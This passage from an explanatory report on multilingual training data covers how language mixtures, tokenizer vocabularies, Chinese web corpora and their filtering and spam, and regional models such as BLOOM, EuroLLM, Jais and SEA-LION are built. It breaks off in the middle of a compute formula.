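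They also compared English and Russian as the main language in mixtures with smaller Slavic or Cyrillic-script languages. The two helped about equally up to a share of 50%. Above that, Russian was slightly better, and a combination of both gave the lowest loss. A closely related language is therefore not always the best one to mix in, although relatedness seems to matter more when a language has very little text of its own.

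In the test of the curse of multilinguality, each 3-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion tokens of other languages. When the other languages kept their proportions from the corpus, English loss was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 of them. With a temperature of 3.3, English loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400, so the model gave the correct next token about 3% less probability on average. Loss in the other languages was also stable with the corpus's proportions, but rose by up to 0.1 with the temperature rule.

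Much of the conflict with ATLAS comes from how the two teams divided the text among languages. With the corpus's own proportions, adding 375 languages cut the 25 largest only from 60 to 55 billion tokens. Languages 201 to 400 shared roughly 10 million tokens, or about 50,000 each. They took up almost no room in the model, so unsurprisingly they did no harm. ATLAS gave every language an equal share, so going from 4 languages to 50 cut each one's share from 25% to 2%. The temperature rule lies between these extremes. It cut the 25 largest languages from 60 to 22 billion tokens, and Foroutan and colleagues did see losses rise with it.

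Foroutan and colleagues blame those losses on data quality, since a higher temperature brings in more text from small languages, whose corpora are often noisy. This is plausible given how many wrong-language pages such corpora contain. However, they did not vary quality separately, and the higher temperature also reduced the amount of text from larger languages. When they kept the earlier languages' text constant, the losses were smaller, so missing text caused part of the effect. *UberWeb* (2026) supports the quality explanation, finding that more careful selection of multilingual text reduced interference in runs of 60 billion to over a trillion tokens. Model size also matters, since the curse was weaker in the larger ATLAS models, and many of the ATLAS models had far fewer than 3 billion parameters.

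In a later study, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) held the number of tokens per language constant and still found that going from 12 languages to 200 raised loss in the original 12. They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only one of them at each layer. This adds capacity without adding much computation per token. With 32 experts, the increase in loss was 83% smaller than in an ordinary model. So the curse of multilinguality is real in small models and comes at least partly from limited capacity. Even when the average loss returned to its earlier level, many of the original languages were still worse off. The main models used at most 590 million parameters per token, which is very small by current standards.

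Evidence from other kinds of models mostly agrees with these findings. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studied models that read text as images. When the amount of text per language was held constant, adding languages made results worse, but using a larger model more than made up for the loss. New languages in a familiar script did as much harm as languages in new scripts. This is consistent with Longpre and colleagues' suggestion that languages with the same script help each other mainly by sharing tokens, since these models have no tokens. Results were less encouraging in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), which trained models to turn informal spellings into standard ones. Performance fell after two or three languages, whether or not the total amount of text grew. However, the task is narrow, and the study did not test whether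 larger models would avoid the decline.

There is no known theoretical reason why the curse of multilinguality must persist. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. But the proof shows only that a good arrangement of meanings in that space exists, and a model may not learn it during training.

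### The best mixture depends on the goal

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, tried to calculate the best shares for ten languages directly. They borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's winnings among its members. In this case the winnings are the reduction in loss on, say, Chinese. Japanese gets credit for the average improvement from adding Japanese to every possible combination of the other nine languages. An exact calculation would require training 1,023 models, so the team used an approximation that needs only one. Their law for the loss in language j is

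Lⱼ = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × (p₁s₁ⱼ + p₂s₂ⱼ + …)^(−γ)

where D is now the total number of tokens, pᵢ is the share of language i and sᵢⱼ is its credit for helping language j, on a scale where the most helpful language has 1. Unlike an earlier law that allowed transfer only within language families, this one can take account of the help that Chinese gets from Japanese. The two languages are unrelated but share many written words, and Cao and colleagues found that Japanese text helped Chinese much more than Spanish text did.

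They searched for the best mixture for each of two goals and trained models to check the results. The first goal was the lowest total loss over ten languages. The second was the highest average score in five languages on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a short passage.

| Mixture | English share, ten languages | Sum of losses | English share, five languages | HellaSwag score |
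|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 24.44 | 20.0% | 34.3% |
| Common Crawl's proportions | 61.4% | 25.49 | 73.9% | 35.4% |
| Best according to ATLAS | 1.5% | 25.35 | 0.1% | 33.8% |
| Best according to ShapleyLaw | 26.0% | 24.11 | 95.7% | 35.6% |

The same method gives a mixture with 26% English when the goal is low loss, and one that is almost entirely English when the goal is a high HellaSwag score. HellaSwag was written in English and then translated, which may be part of the reason. The HellaSwag scores are also close together and not far above the 25% that guessing would give, so they are weak evidence for training mostly on English. Giving each language an equal share came close to the best result for loss, and beat the mixture that Cao and colleagues derived from ATLAS. The team that designed the winning method ran the loss comparison, using small models of 243 million parameters.

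### How the tokenizer divides its vocabulary

Before training starts, the developer also divides the model's vocabulary among languages, usually with less publicity. The vocabulary has a fixed number of tokens, such as 64,000 in ATLAS, which all the languages share. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, a program starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, "government" soon becomes one token, while a Hindi word with the same meaning may remain split into several.

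The mix of languages in this sample determines which languages get long tokens and so need fewer of them to encode a text. Chung and colleagues built a new vocabulary for each of their sampling rules. More equal sampling produced more tokens in scripts such as Devanagari, which Hindi uses, and fewer in the Latin script, and it made tokens shorter overall. Space in a shared vocabulary that helps one language is unavailable to another, and Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a vocabulary made training less efficient, especially for English.

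The usual way to compare languages is to translate the same sentences and count tokens. *Phonemes to the Rescue* (2026) defines a language's parity as

parity = average of (tokens in the language / tokens in English)

A parity of 3 means a sentence takes three times as many tokens as its English version. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025) cites studies that found differences of up to 13 and 15 times, the largest mostly in languages with non-Latin scripts or complicated word forms. The gap between languages varies widely among newer tokenizers. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) measured tokens per character in six languages and found that Google's Gemma 3 used 0.31 to 0.48, while TinyAya, another multilingual model, used 0.29 to 2.44. A figure above 1 means the tokenizer breaks single characters into several pieces. Separate vocabularies for each language narrowed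 the range to 0.21 to 0.27.

Companies often charge by the token, and each token takes time to produce, so an answer costs more and takes longer in a language that needs more tokens for the same content. The model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once. If that limit is 120,000 tokens, text in a language with a parity of 3 can hold only as much content as 40,000 tokens of English.

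Tables of token shares also overstate how much content the training data has in languages with high parity. If a language with a parity of 3 gets 3% of the tokens, it has only as much content as English would have with 1%.

A fairer vocabulary does not guarantee a better model. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) cites large experiments in which token counts did not reliably predict performance. Replacing the vocabulary with raw bytes would not remove the inequality between languages. *MoTo* (2026) points out that such a system is equal per byte by definition. But Hindi characters take up more bytes than English letters, so Hindi sentences would still be longer. There are easier ways to reduce the inequality. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites work in which giving badly served languages more of the vocabulary cut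 their tokens per word by 15 to 30%.

### Loss, test scores and values

All these methods choose shares to lower prediction loss or raise test scores, but the two measures do not always agree. Cao and colleagues found that when a language's loss was lower, its test scores were usually higher. But when Foroutan and colleagues trained models on English and 25 other languages, English loss was almost the same under both sampling rules (2.678 and 2.675), while the average English test score was 50% with the corpus's own proportions and 43% with the temperature rule. They attribute the higher score to transfer from related languages such as German, but such transfer should also have lowered the loss.

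Developers also have to decide how much weight to give each language. A plain sum of losses gives Croatian as much weight as English, and weighting by number of speakers would favour Chinese and Hindi. Cao and colleagues' method works with any set of weights but can't be used to determine which set is right.

None of these studies measured the values their models express. Models trained on two different Arabic corpora, one from government newspapers and one from personal blogs, could have similar losses but give very different answers about politics. Many small-language corpora are largely scripture and encyclopedia articles, so a rule that repeats a small language's text 15 times may repeat the same scripture 15 times. That could plausibly make a model's answers in that language more religious, but testing it would require training models on the same text with different amounts of repetition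 and asking them the same questions about belief and family life.

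## How Chinese models and their corpora are built

Chinese makes up a much smaller share of Common Crawl than of the world's speakers. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each monthly crawl contains about a terabyte of Chinese text, or 5% of the total. The share is small partly because people in China do much of their writing in apps such as WeChat, where web crawlers can read very little. Nobody outside the companies that run these apps knows how much text the apps hold.

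This favors developers that own a platform. Baidu, which runs a large Chinese search engine, could train on articles from its own publishing platform, forums and question-and-answer site. Most of its early competitors depended on Common Crawl and books.

### Text without spaces

Written Chinese has no spaces and many words are longer than one character, so a program has to work out where each word ends. Some text can be divided in more than one way. The characters 南京市长江大桥 normally mean "Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge", with a break after the third character. With a break after the fourth, they mean "Nanjing mayor Jiang Daqiao".

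Google's Chinese version of BERT, an early language model, avoided the problem by treating every character as a token. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) argued in *CPM* that this loses some of the meaning of longer words. They used a program to split text into words, then built a vocabulary of common words and single characters. A special token marks each split, so the original text can be restored exactly.

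Many later models use byte-pair encoding. In English, it normally stops joining characters at a space, so a token is at most one word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a slogan that appears on thousands of spam pages can become a single token. For their 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues trained one vocabulary of 150,000 tokens on Chinese pages from Common Crawl and another on English pages. They classed 76,404 of the Chinese tokens as polluted, for example by pornography or gambling, but only 413 of the English ones. This difference doesn't mean that the English web has less spam, because an English slogan usually has several words, each of which may look harmless as a token.

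Commercial models have the same problem. According to the audit, researchers reported in 2024 that many of the longest Chinese tokens in OpenAI's GPT-4o were phrases linked to spam, pornography, gambling or scams. In January 2026, users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex began reporting Chinese gambling phrases in the middle of its output.

### The first large Chinese corpora

Developers built the first large Chinese corpora in 2020 and 2021, for models that are now far out of date. Their reports are still useful because they list sources and sizes that many later reports leave out.

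Little open Chinese text was available. Xu, Zhang and Dong (2020) reported in *CLUECorpus 2020* that Chinese Wikipedia was 1.1 GB and English Wikipedia 16 GB. They filtered Common Crawl's archives from July to December 2019 with rules adapted from those Google had used for C4. They deleted anything after the last Chinese full stop, question mark or closing quotation mark in each text, and kept only one copy of any repeated four-sentence passage. They also removed sentences containing a word from a list of obscene words, whereas C4's rules removed the whole page. The resulting corpus was 100 GB, or 35 billion characters.

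Xu and colleagues then trained two small models, one on 1 GB of this text and one on 1 GB of Wikipedia. The first averaged 65.0 on four Chinese tests and the second 64.5. These results suggest that the filtered web text was about as useful as Wikipedia, though the gap is too small to show that it was better. A second project from the same organisation, *CLUE* (2020), combined the web corpus with two others, for a total of 214 GB.

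Corpora grew about fiftyfold in less than two years. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, reduced nearly 80 TB of raw data to 1.1 TB for a model that Huawei and its partners built. Baidu's *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) describes a 4 TB corpus, and *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 5 TB corpus from the server maker Inspur. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built WuDao, a corpus between these in size. The shares in the table are calculated from reported token counts for ERNIE 3.0 and reported file sizes for the others.

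| Corpus | Size | Largest model, parameters | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUECorpus2020 | 100 GB | Small BERT-type models | Common Crawl |
| CPM | 100 GB | 2.6 billion | Encyclopedias 40%, web pages 39%, stories 10%, news 10% |
| PanGu-α | 1.1 TB | 200 billion | Common Crawl 65%, e-books 27%, news 3%, encyclopedias 2% |
| WuDao 2.0 | 2.3 TB Chinese, 0.3 TB English | 1.75 trillion | Mostly web pages |
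| ERNIE 3.0 | 4 TB | 260 billion | Web pages 58%, novels 18%, two collections of mostly Baidu text 11% |
| Yuan 1.0 | 5 TB | 245 billion | Common Crawl 82%, books 13% |

The WuDao model has seven times as many parameters as the others, but as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only some of them at a time. It also trained on less text than the corpus contains. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023) puts its training text at 1.2 TB in Chinese and English, and notes that the details are unknown. Outsiders got only a small part of the corpus. *MindLLM* (2023) says the corpus came from 3 billion web pages with a high density of text, and that MindLLM's developers used a version of about 200 GB. *CLOWER* (2022) counts 72 billion characters in a public version of that size.

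File sizes can also be misleading, since a Chinese character takes up three bytes. Yuan 1.0's 5 TB corpus therefore contains about 1.7 trillion characters. The largest Yuan model was trained on only 180 billion tokens, so its training left out most of the corpus.

Baidu's largest model reused the ERNIE 3.0 corpus and added some machine-written text. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) had the smaller ERNIE 3.0 write new endings for the opening sentences of two million natural paragraphs. They trained Titan to tell the originals from the rewritten versions so that it could later discard its own less credible answers. They also labelled texts by attributes such as genre, topic and sentiment so that a user could ask for, say, a positive article about sport.

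### How Yuan 1.0 filtered its text

Wu and colleagues give the amount of text from each source before and after filtering:

| Source | Raw data | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 2017–2021 | 866,304 GB | 4,200 GB | 0.5% |
| Public datasets (Sogou web pages and news) | 16,797 GB | 268 GB | 1.6% |
| Books | 4,020 GB | 655 GB | 16% |
| Encyclopedias | 37 GB | 10.5 GB | 28% |

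The first program extracted the article from each web page. It dropped paragraphs that did not end in punctuation or that had no Chinese or English characters. It then removed articles that had fewer than 30 Chinese characters or were less than 60% Chinese by character count. These steps cut the Common Crawl data from 866,304 GB to 12,200 GB. Most of what they removed was page code and other languages, but the 60% rule probably also removed many useful bilingual pages, such as programming tutorials.

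Next, the program converted traditional characters to simplified ones, applied a list of sensitive words and deleted stray symbols. Using human-labelled examples, a BERT-based classifier then sorted the remaining articles into high quality, low quality and advertisements. It removed about 2 TB across all sources, half of it advertising. Reviewers checked samples of the rejected advertisements and found that on average only 1.6% was good text, or about 16 GB in a terabyte, which the team considered an acceptable loss. Finally, the program removed duplicates, and the team trained only on articles of more than 150 characters.

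Common Crawl text shrank by 8,000 GB after the language step, and the classifier can account for only about 2,000 GB of that. Converting characters removes no text, so the sensitive-word list, the deletion of symbols and the removal of duplicates must have taken out the other 6,000 GB or so, which is about half of the Chinese text. Wu and colleagues do not say how much each step removed. If the word list accounted for even half of the 6,000 GB, it removed more text than the quality classifier did.

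The list had 9,759 words in two classes. A word in the "black" class removed the whole article, and one in the "blue" class removed only its paragraph. PanGu-α's list had only 724 words, and a document had to contain more than three of them to be removed. Neither team names the words in its account of its filtering. They could be about sex, politics or both, since Chinese rules restrict both.

Zeng and colleagues filtered web pages and e-books with a list of political words, but removed only duplicates from news and encyclopedias. The list would remove praise of a policy along with criticism of it, so if they had applied it to every source, PanGu-α might simply have learned less about sensitive subjects. Instead, what it learned about them probably came disproportionately from news and encyclopedia articles, which mainland editors had already checked.

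### Spam in open corpora

The 2026 audit shows how much cleaning matters. Zhang and colleagues sampled 11 open corpora, trained a vocabulary on each sample and searched the web for its tokens. A language model then used the search results to sort the tokens into normal content and five kinds of pollution. It was 97% accurate on tokens experts had labelled. The table shows eight of the corpora.

| Corpus | Chinese text | Type | Polluted share |
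|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR (2023 release) | 1.4 TB | Multilingual, little filtering | 83.4% |
| mC4 | 71 GB | Multilingual, C4-style rules | 25.4% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 5.4 TB | Multilingual, filtered | 5.0% |
| CulturaX | 641 GB | mC4 and OSCAR, cleaned again | 3.4% |
| MAP-CC (web part) | 1.4 TB | Chinese | 0.7% |
| SkyPile | 620 GB | Chinese | 0.6% |
| CCI3-HQ | 518 GB | Chinese, from "trusted" sources | 0.6% |
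| WuDao (public part) | 200 GB | Chinese | 0.5% |

The polluted share of Common Crawl's Chinese text was 35% in February 2021, 63% in February 2023, 35% in February 2024 and 80% in February 2026. Most of the polluted text in 2026 was pornography.

These percentages count tokens, not pages, and only tokens with at least three Chinese characters. This leaves out most ordinary words and keeps slogans that spam sites repeat. The pollution categories are also broad enough to include "watch online" and the name of the popular game *Honor of Kings*. The share of spam pages in the 2026 crawl could therefore be well below 80%. Part of the change from year to year may come from which sites the crawler happened to visit. The ranking of the corpora is more reliable than the percentages, because the differences are large and the method was the same for all the corpora.

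Multilingual corpora have the most polluted Chinese text, probably because their developers used much the same rules for dozens of languages. In mC4, 25% of the Chinese text is polluted, and gambling advertising accounts for 23 of those percentage points. Developers outside China who take their Chinese text from mC4 therefore get a lot of gambling advertising. CulturaX combines mC4 with OSCAR, but extra cleaning reduces its polluted share to 3.4%.

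Lists of banned words are unlikely to solve the problem. Of 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora, 96% appeared in only one corpus, and the vocabulary of gambling and pornography sites changed quickly between crawls. Some phrases also consist of harmless parts. In the audit's example, the Chinese word for "Philippines" and one that can mean "apply for a PhD" together form the name of a gambling brand.

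The Chinese corpora with the least spam come from a narrower, selected range of publishers. The developers of CCI3-HQ started from sources they considered trustworthy. For a mainland institute, these could well be official and state-run sites. If so, the corpus would contain less spam but more text that the government controls.

### Encyclopedias, news and Baidu's platforms

Developers repeat some sources during training, which gives those sources far more influence on a model than their size suggests. Training for the 200-billion-parameter PanGu-α model covered its encyclopedias three times and its news 2.2 times, but only 85% of its Common Crawl text and 41% of its e-books. For the two smaller PanGu-α models, news and encyclopedias together made up about 45% of the training mix, and Common Crawl only 10%.

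Baidu's report on ERNIE 3.0 gives the number of tokens in each source and how many times Baidu repeated them. Web pages make up 58% of the tokens before repetition and 26% after it. Two other collections together rise from 11% to 54%. One is from Baidu's earlier ERNIE 2.0 and includes encyclopedia articles. The other contains text from Baidu's search platforms, including Baijiahao (articles), Zhidao (questions and answers) and Tieba (forums). These shares are approximate because Baidu shortened long documents before repeating the data, and it repeated the data for only one part of the model's training. Still, they suggest that Baidu's own platforms influenced that part at least as much as the rest of the web did.

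Most of the encyclopedia text in these corpora cannot come from Wikipedia. Chinese Wikipedia had 1.1 GB of text, while CPM used about 40 GB of encyclopedia articles and PanGu-α 22 GB. Zeng and colleagues, who built PanGu-α, name Baidu Baike and Sogou Baike, two mainland encyclopedias, as their main sources of this text. The choice of encyclopedia could affect the values models express, because Baidu Baike has to follow mainland censorship rules and Wikipedia, which mainland China blocks, does not. Their articles on Taiwan's status or the 1989 Tiananmen protests can therefore differ greatly. None of these teams tested whether this choice changed their model's answers.

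A similar question applies to news, since mainland outlets publish under state supervision and the state coordinates some of their text. PanGu-α dates from 2021, but its news archive covers only 1992 to 2011. Newer articles could still have come in through Common Crawl.

The PanGu-α, ERNIE 3.0 and Yuan 1.0 reports do not list Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site whose users often write long answers, as a source. Some of its pages may have reached these models through web crawls.

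### Taiwan, Hong Kong and the two scripts

Mainland China uses simplified Chinese characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. The PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 teams converted all traditional characters in their web data to simplified ones. This keeps Taiwanese and Hong Kong pages in the corpus but removes the clearest sign of where they came from.

Converting traditional characters to simplified ones does not turn Taiwanese usage into mainland usage. The Taiwanese word for "software", 軟體, becomes 软体 when converted character by character. On the mainland, 软体 means "soft-bodied", as in molluscs, and the word for software is 软件. Some converters also replace whole words, which leaves even less of the Taiwanese usage.

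Xu and colleagues excluded traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean from their vocabulary, which had 8,021 tokens. The vocabulary of Google's Chinese BERT had 21,128, including 3,264 for traditional Chinese. Models with the smaller vocabulary trained about 15% faster and scored about the same on Chinese tests. But these tests came from mainland companies or were translated from English, so they did not measure how much worse the models had become at reading traditional Chinese text, such as a Taipei newspaper.

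The individual sources these teams name are mostly from the mainland, such as Baidu and Sogou. Text from Taiwan and Hong Kong probably came mainly through Common Crawl, and none of the teams says how much they used. In a model that keeps both scripts, traditional characters could act as a cue for Taiwanese or Hong Kong views, because the characters and the views appear together in the training text. A model trained only on text converted to a single script cannot learn that connection, though it can still learn the views.

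### What a mostly Chinese corpus does for a model

A mostly Chinese corpus seems to help with Chinese tasks, but the comparisons do not show why. *ERNIE 3.0* compares Baidu's model with CPM-2, which was trained on WuDao's mix of about 90% Chinese and 10% English, and with Google's multilingual mT5. All three had further training on each task.

| Task | ERNIE 3.0 (Chinese) | CPM-2 (mostly Chinese) | mT5 (101 languages) |
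|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Chinese posts (ROUGE-L) | 48.5 | 35.9 | 34.8 |
| Chinese maths problems solved | 75.0% | 69.4% | 61.6% |
| Translating English into Chinese (BLEU) | 26.8 | 26.2 | 24.0 |

ROUGE-L and BLEU measure how closely a model's text matches a human-written reference. The model with the most Chinese text did best on all three tasks, and the multilingual model did worst. However, the models also differ in design, and ERNIE 3.0 had additional training on a database of facts. The gambling advertisements in mC4, the source of mT5's Chinese text, may have lowered its scores as much as the low share of Chinese. All three tasks require answers in Chinese or in numbers, so they don't measure how much a Chinese corpus weakens a model's English.

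Open projects allow better tests of how the mix of languages in training data affects a model. Chinese Tiny LLM, from 2024, has 2 billion parameters. Its developers trained it mainly on MAP-CC, an open corpus of about 800 billion Chinese tokens, and added English text and code. Because MAP-CC is public, other researchers could train the same model with different shares of Chinese and English and measure how its performance changes in each language.

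### The turn to English, code and other languages

Developers soon moved away from corpora that were almost entirely Chinese. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) describes GLM-130B as a bilingual English and Chinese model trained on over 400 billion tokens. It reports that Baichuan 2, a multilingual series, was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's first Qwen models on up to 3 trillion tokens of text and code.

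Recent reports give little detail about languages. *GLM-4.5* (2025), on a later model in the GLM series, states that most of the pretraining documents were English and Chinese web pages, but doesn't give the share of each language. The other sources were social media, books, papers and code. The developers sorted documents by quality and trained the model on the best group more than three times. *GLM-5* (2026), on the next model, describes a classifier used to find useful facts on pages of medium or low quality. The developers trained it partly on Wikipedia entries, so it probably favours the subjects that Wikipedia covers.

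The newest reports divide their data by subject instead of language. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, lists six categories, including code, mathematics and common knowledge. It mentions Chinese only as one source of mathematics. The report cites Penedo and colleagues for its web text, which suggests that Kuaishou used their multilingual FineWeb2 corpus. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other text. DeepSeek enlarged the part in other languages to capture more rare knowledge "across different cultures", but its description of the data does not list the languages added or the amount of each.

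The supply of Chinese text gives a rough idea of how much of DeepSeek's corpus is Chinese. HPLT 3.0, one of the largest open collections, has 2.97 trillion tokens of simplified Chinese, taken from Common Crawl and Internet Archive crawls between 2012 and 2024. Used once, all of that text would make up about 9% of DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens. The real share could be well above 9%, because DeepSeek may also run its own crawls, buy books or repeat its best Chinese text, and its tokenizer would give a different count. But it would be very hard to fill most of a corpus that size with Chinese.

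The reports also differ on text written by machines:

- DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated web pages, to reduce the risk that a model gets worse by learning from other models' output.
- The GLM-5 developers excluded synthetic, AI-generated and template-based text. They mention this in connection with mathematics and science, so it may not apply to their web pages.
- Kuaishou deliberately added synthetic mathematics problems with solutions, and synthetic programming tasks.

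None of these descriptions gives the share of synthetic text by language. This matters for values because the model that wrote the synthetic text may have been trained mostly on another language.

Much of the knowledge in a recent model from a Chinese company may therefore come from English pages, scientific papers and code, and the developer's nationality is a poor guide to what is in the training data.

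## How models for other languages and regions are built

Few languages have as much text online as Chinese, and most countries lack a company like Baidu that owns the sites where people write. Developers elsewhere can train a new model on many languages, train a new model on one regional language and English, or continue training an existing model on local text (continued pretraining). Training a new model costs far more than continued pretraining, but it lets the developer choose the whole corpus.

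### BLOOM and its volunteers

BigScience, a research collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face and French researchers started in 2021, released the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022. BLOOM is long out of date, but its training corpus, ROOTS, is still worth studying because volunteers chose most of the sources.

*BLOOM* (2022) explains how the project chose its 46 natural languages. The project began with eight of the world's largest languages and invited fluent speakers of each to help. On the advice of language communities, it extended its coverage from Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which includes Yoruba and Zulu, and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any group of three or more fluent speakers could then add a language if they agreed to select its sources and guide its filtering. German, Russian and Japanese are missing, although Russian is the second most common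 language in Common Crawl.

Volunteers listed possible sources, such as newspapers and book collections, at online events in late 2021, one of which dealt only with Basque. In *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources*, McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues (2022) report 192 entries from 41 participants, fewer people than they had wanted. Chinese appeared in fewer entries than French, Spanish or Vietnamese. The researchers attribute the imbalance partly to which sources exist and partly to where the contributors came from and which languages they knew.

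Volunteers also proposed 456 websites to cover more of the countries where the larger languages are used. The team took these pages from Common Crawl's archives instead of crawling the sites itself (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*). Together with sites from the catalogue, the list had 614 domains, 48 of which were not in the archives. The volunteers could therefore select only from sites that Common Crawl had already collected.

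Selected sources supplied 62% of the text. The other 38% came from a general web crawl, which native speakers helped to filter, partly because the selected sources were too small for a model of this size. Some of the resulting amounts were:

| Language | Text in ROOTS | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 GB | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 GB | 16% |
| French | 208 GB | 13% |
| Spanish | 175 GB | 11% |
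| Bengali | 18.6 GB | 1.2% |
| Catalan | 17.8 GB | 1.1% |
| Basque | 2.4 GB | 0.15% |
| All Niger-Congo languages | 0.4 GB | 0.03% |

Catalan has about 10 million speakers and Bengali well over 200 million, yet they have nearly the same amount of text measured in bytes. Because a Bengali character takes three bytes, Catalan has more than twice as many characters. Basque, with under a million speakers, has five times as much text as about twenty African languages combined. The method favoured languages with well-organised researchers and good digital archives. Organisation alone was not enough, since the African languages also had active volunteers but ended up with almost no text.

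### Apertus and EuroLLM

Two later European projects also trained models from scratch on many languages. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text is not in English, and most of that comes from FineWeb2. The team kept every language at its natural frequency instead of raising the share of small ones, so most of the languages have very little text.

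The Apertus team also excluded every site whose owner had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, including from older crawls. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages, which slightly reduced English's share of the corpus.

EuroLLM covers fewer languages: the 24 official ones of the European Union and 11 others, including Arabic, Chinese and Ukrainian. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model with 22 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, roughly 90% of them in the first of three phases. Its corpus builds on that of a smaller model, for which *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) gives these shares:

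| Phase | English | Code and mathematics | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Second | 32.5% | 7% | 60.5% |
| Third | 32.5% | 23% | 44.5% |

The EuroLLM team compared its finished assistant with others. In the table, MMLU is a broad exam in English, MMMLU is its counterpart in other languages (here only EU ones), and the last column gives translation scores out of 100.

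| Model | MMLU, English | MMMLU, EU languages | Translation, EU languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 69.8 | 65.6 | 88.9 |
| Apertus-70B | 67.9 | 61.7 | 85.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B (American, mainly English) | 80.1 | 68.2 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 80.4 | 75.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen-3-32B (Alibaba) | 84.0 | 79.9 | 86.0 |

EuroLLM scores only 4 points lower in the EU languages than in English, while OLMo scores 12 points lower, so a multilingual corpus does seem to narrow the gap between languages. But OLMo still answers more questions correctly in the EU languages, because its English score is much higher. Gemma matches EuroLLM at translation and scores 10 points higher on knowledge. OLMo and Gemma date from 2025, so EuroLLM is probably further behind today's best models.

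The scores also depend on post-training as well as the corpus. Before post-training, Apertus-70B was ahead of EuroLLM-22B, and a new post-training recipe alone raised EuroLLM's MMMLU score from 61.2 to 65.6. MMMLU is also a poor test of whether a model knows about Slovenian law or Portuguese schools, because it extends an exam written in English.

### Arabic and English from scratch

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and its partners have trained bilingual models since 2023. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) reports that the first, a 13-billion-parameter model, clearly beat other open models in Arabic and was competitive in English despite being trained on much less English text. *Jais 2* (2026) describes two successors with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and a corpus of roughly 2.2 trillion tokens, of which 624 billion are Arabic.

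The team reached that figure partly by relaxing its filters, which used to reject a document for even a little noise. The new filters clean the document and reject it only if most of it is noise. The team also added about 26 billion tokens of carefully selected text, including poetry, literature, textbooks and religious works, and had experts review the religious texts by hand. Dialects make up only about 600 million tokens, or 0.1% of the Arabic text, although most everyday conversation in the Arab world is in dialect.

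To set the mixture, the team ran 56 small experiments. With a fixed number of tokens, one part Arabic to two parts English worked well but would have left some of the Arabic unused. The team therefore tried ratios of 1:1.5 and 1:1 on models with 6.7 billion parameters, and 1:1.5 gave better Arabic scores despite containing less Arabic. The final mixture for the model, one of the best-known Arabic models, was 28% Arabic, 40% general web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic text.

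### Adapting an existing model

Qatar began by both training a model from scratch and adapting an existing one. *Fanar* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that the Qatar Computing Research Institute trained from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens, 40% of them Arabic. The institute also adapted Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the adapted model was stronger. For the next generation, it stopped training from scratch. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute trained Gemma-3-27B further on about 120 billion tokens, about an eighth of the number used to train the first model from scratch.

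Developers in Southeast Asia have also mostly taken this approach. For *Sailor*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) continued training Alibaba's Qwen1.5 on 200 to 400 billion tokens, mainly in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Lao. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes a series of models from Singapore. The team tested different data mixtures in trial runs of 10 billion tokens each, then chose 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code, for a total of 200 billion tokens.

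*OpenSeal* (2026) gives the main reasons for adapting an existing model. The model keeps its English and Chinese, and it starts with a fair command of Indonesian and Thai. Developers can also switch to a better starting model when one appears. The newest SEA-LION starts from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and is trained on another 150 billion tokens (*SEA-LION-v4.8*, 2026).

Longpre and colleagues tested how much text a developer needs before training a model from scratch works better than adapting a multilingual one. For each of eight languages, they trained models of 2 billion parameters both ways, using text in that language alone. The adapted models were ahead at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

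The crossover comes later for larger models. Longpre and colleagues fitted this formula for the computation a new model needs to catch up:

C ≈ 1.1 million × N^1.65

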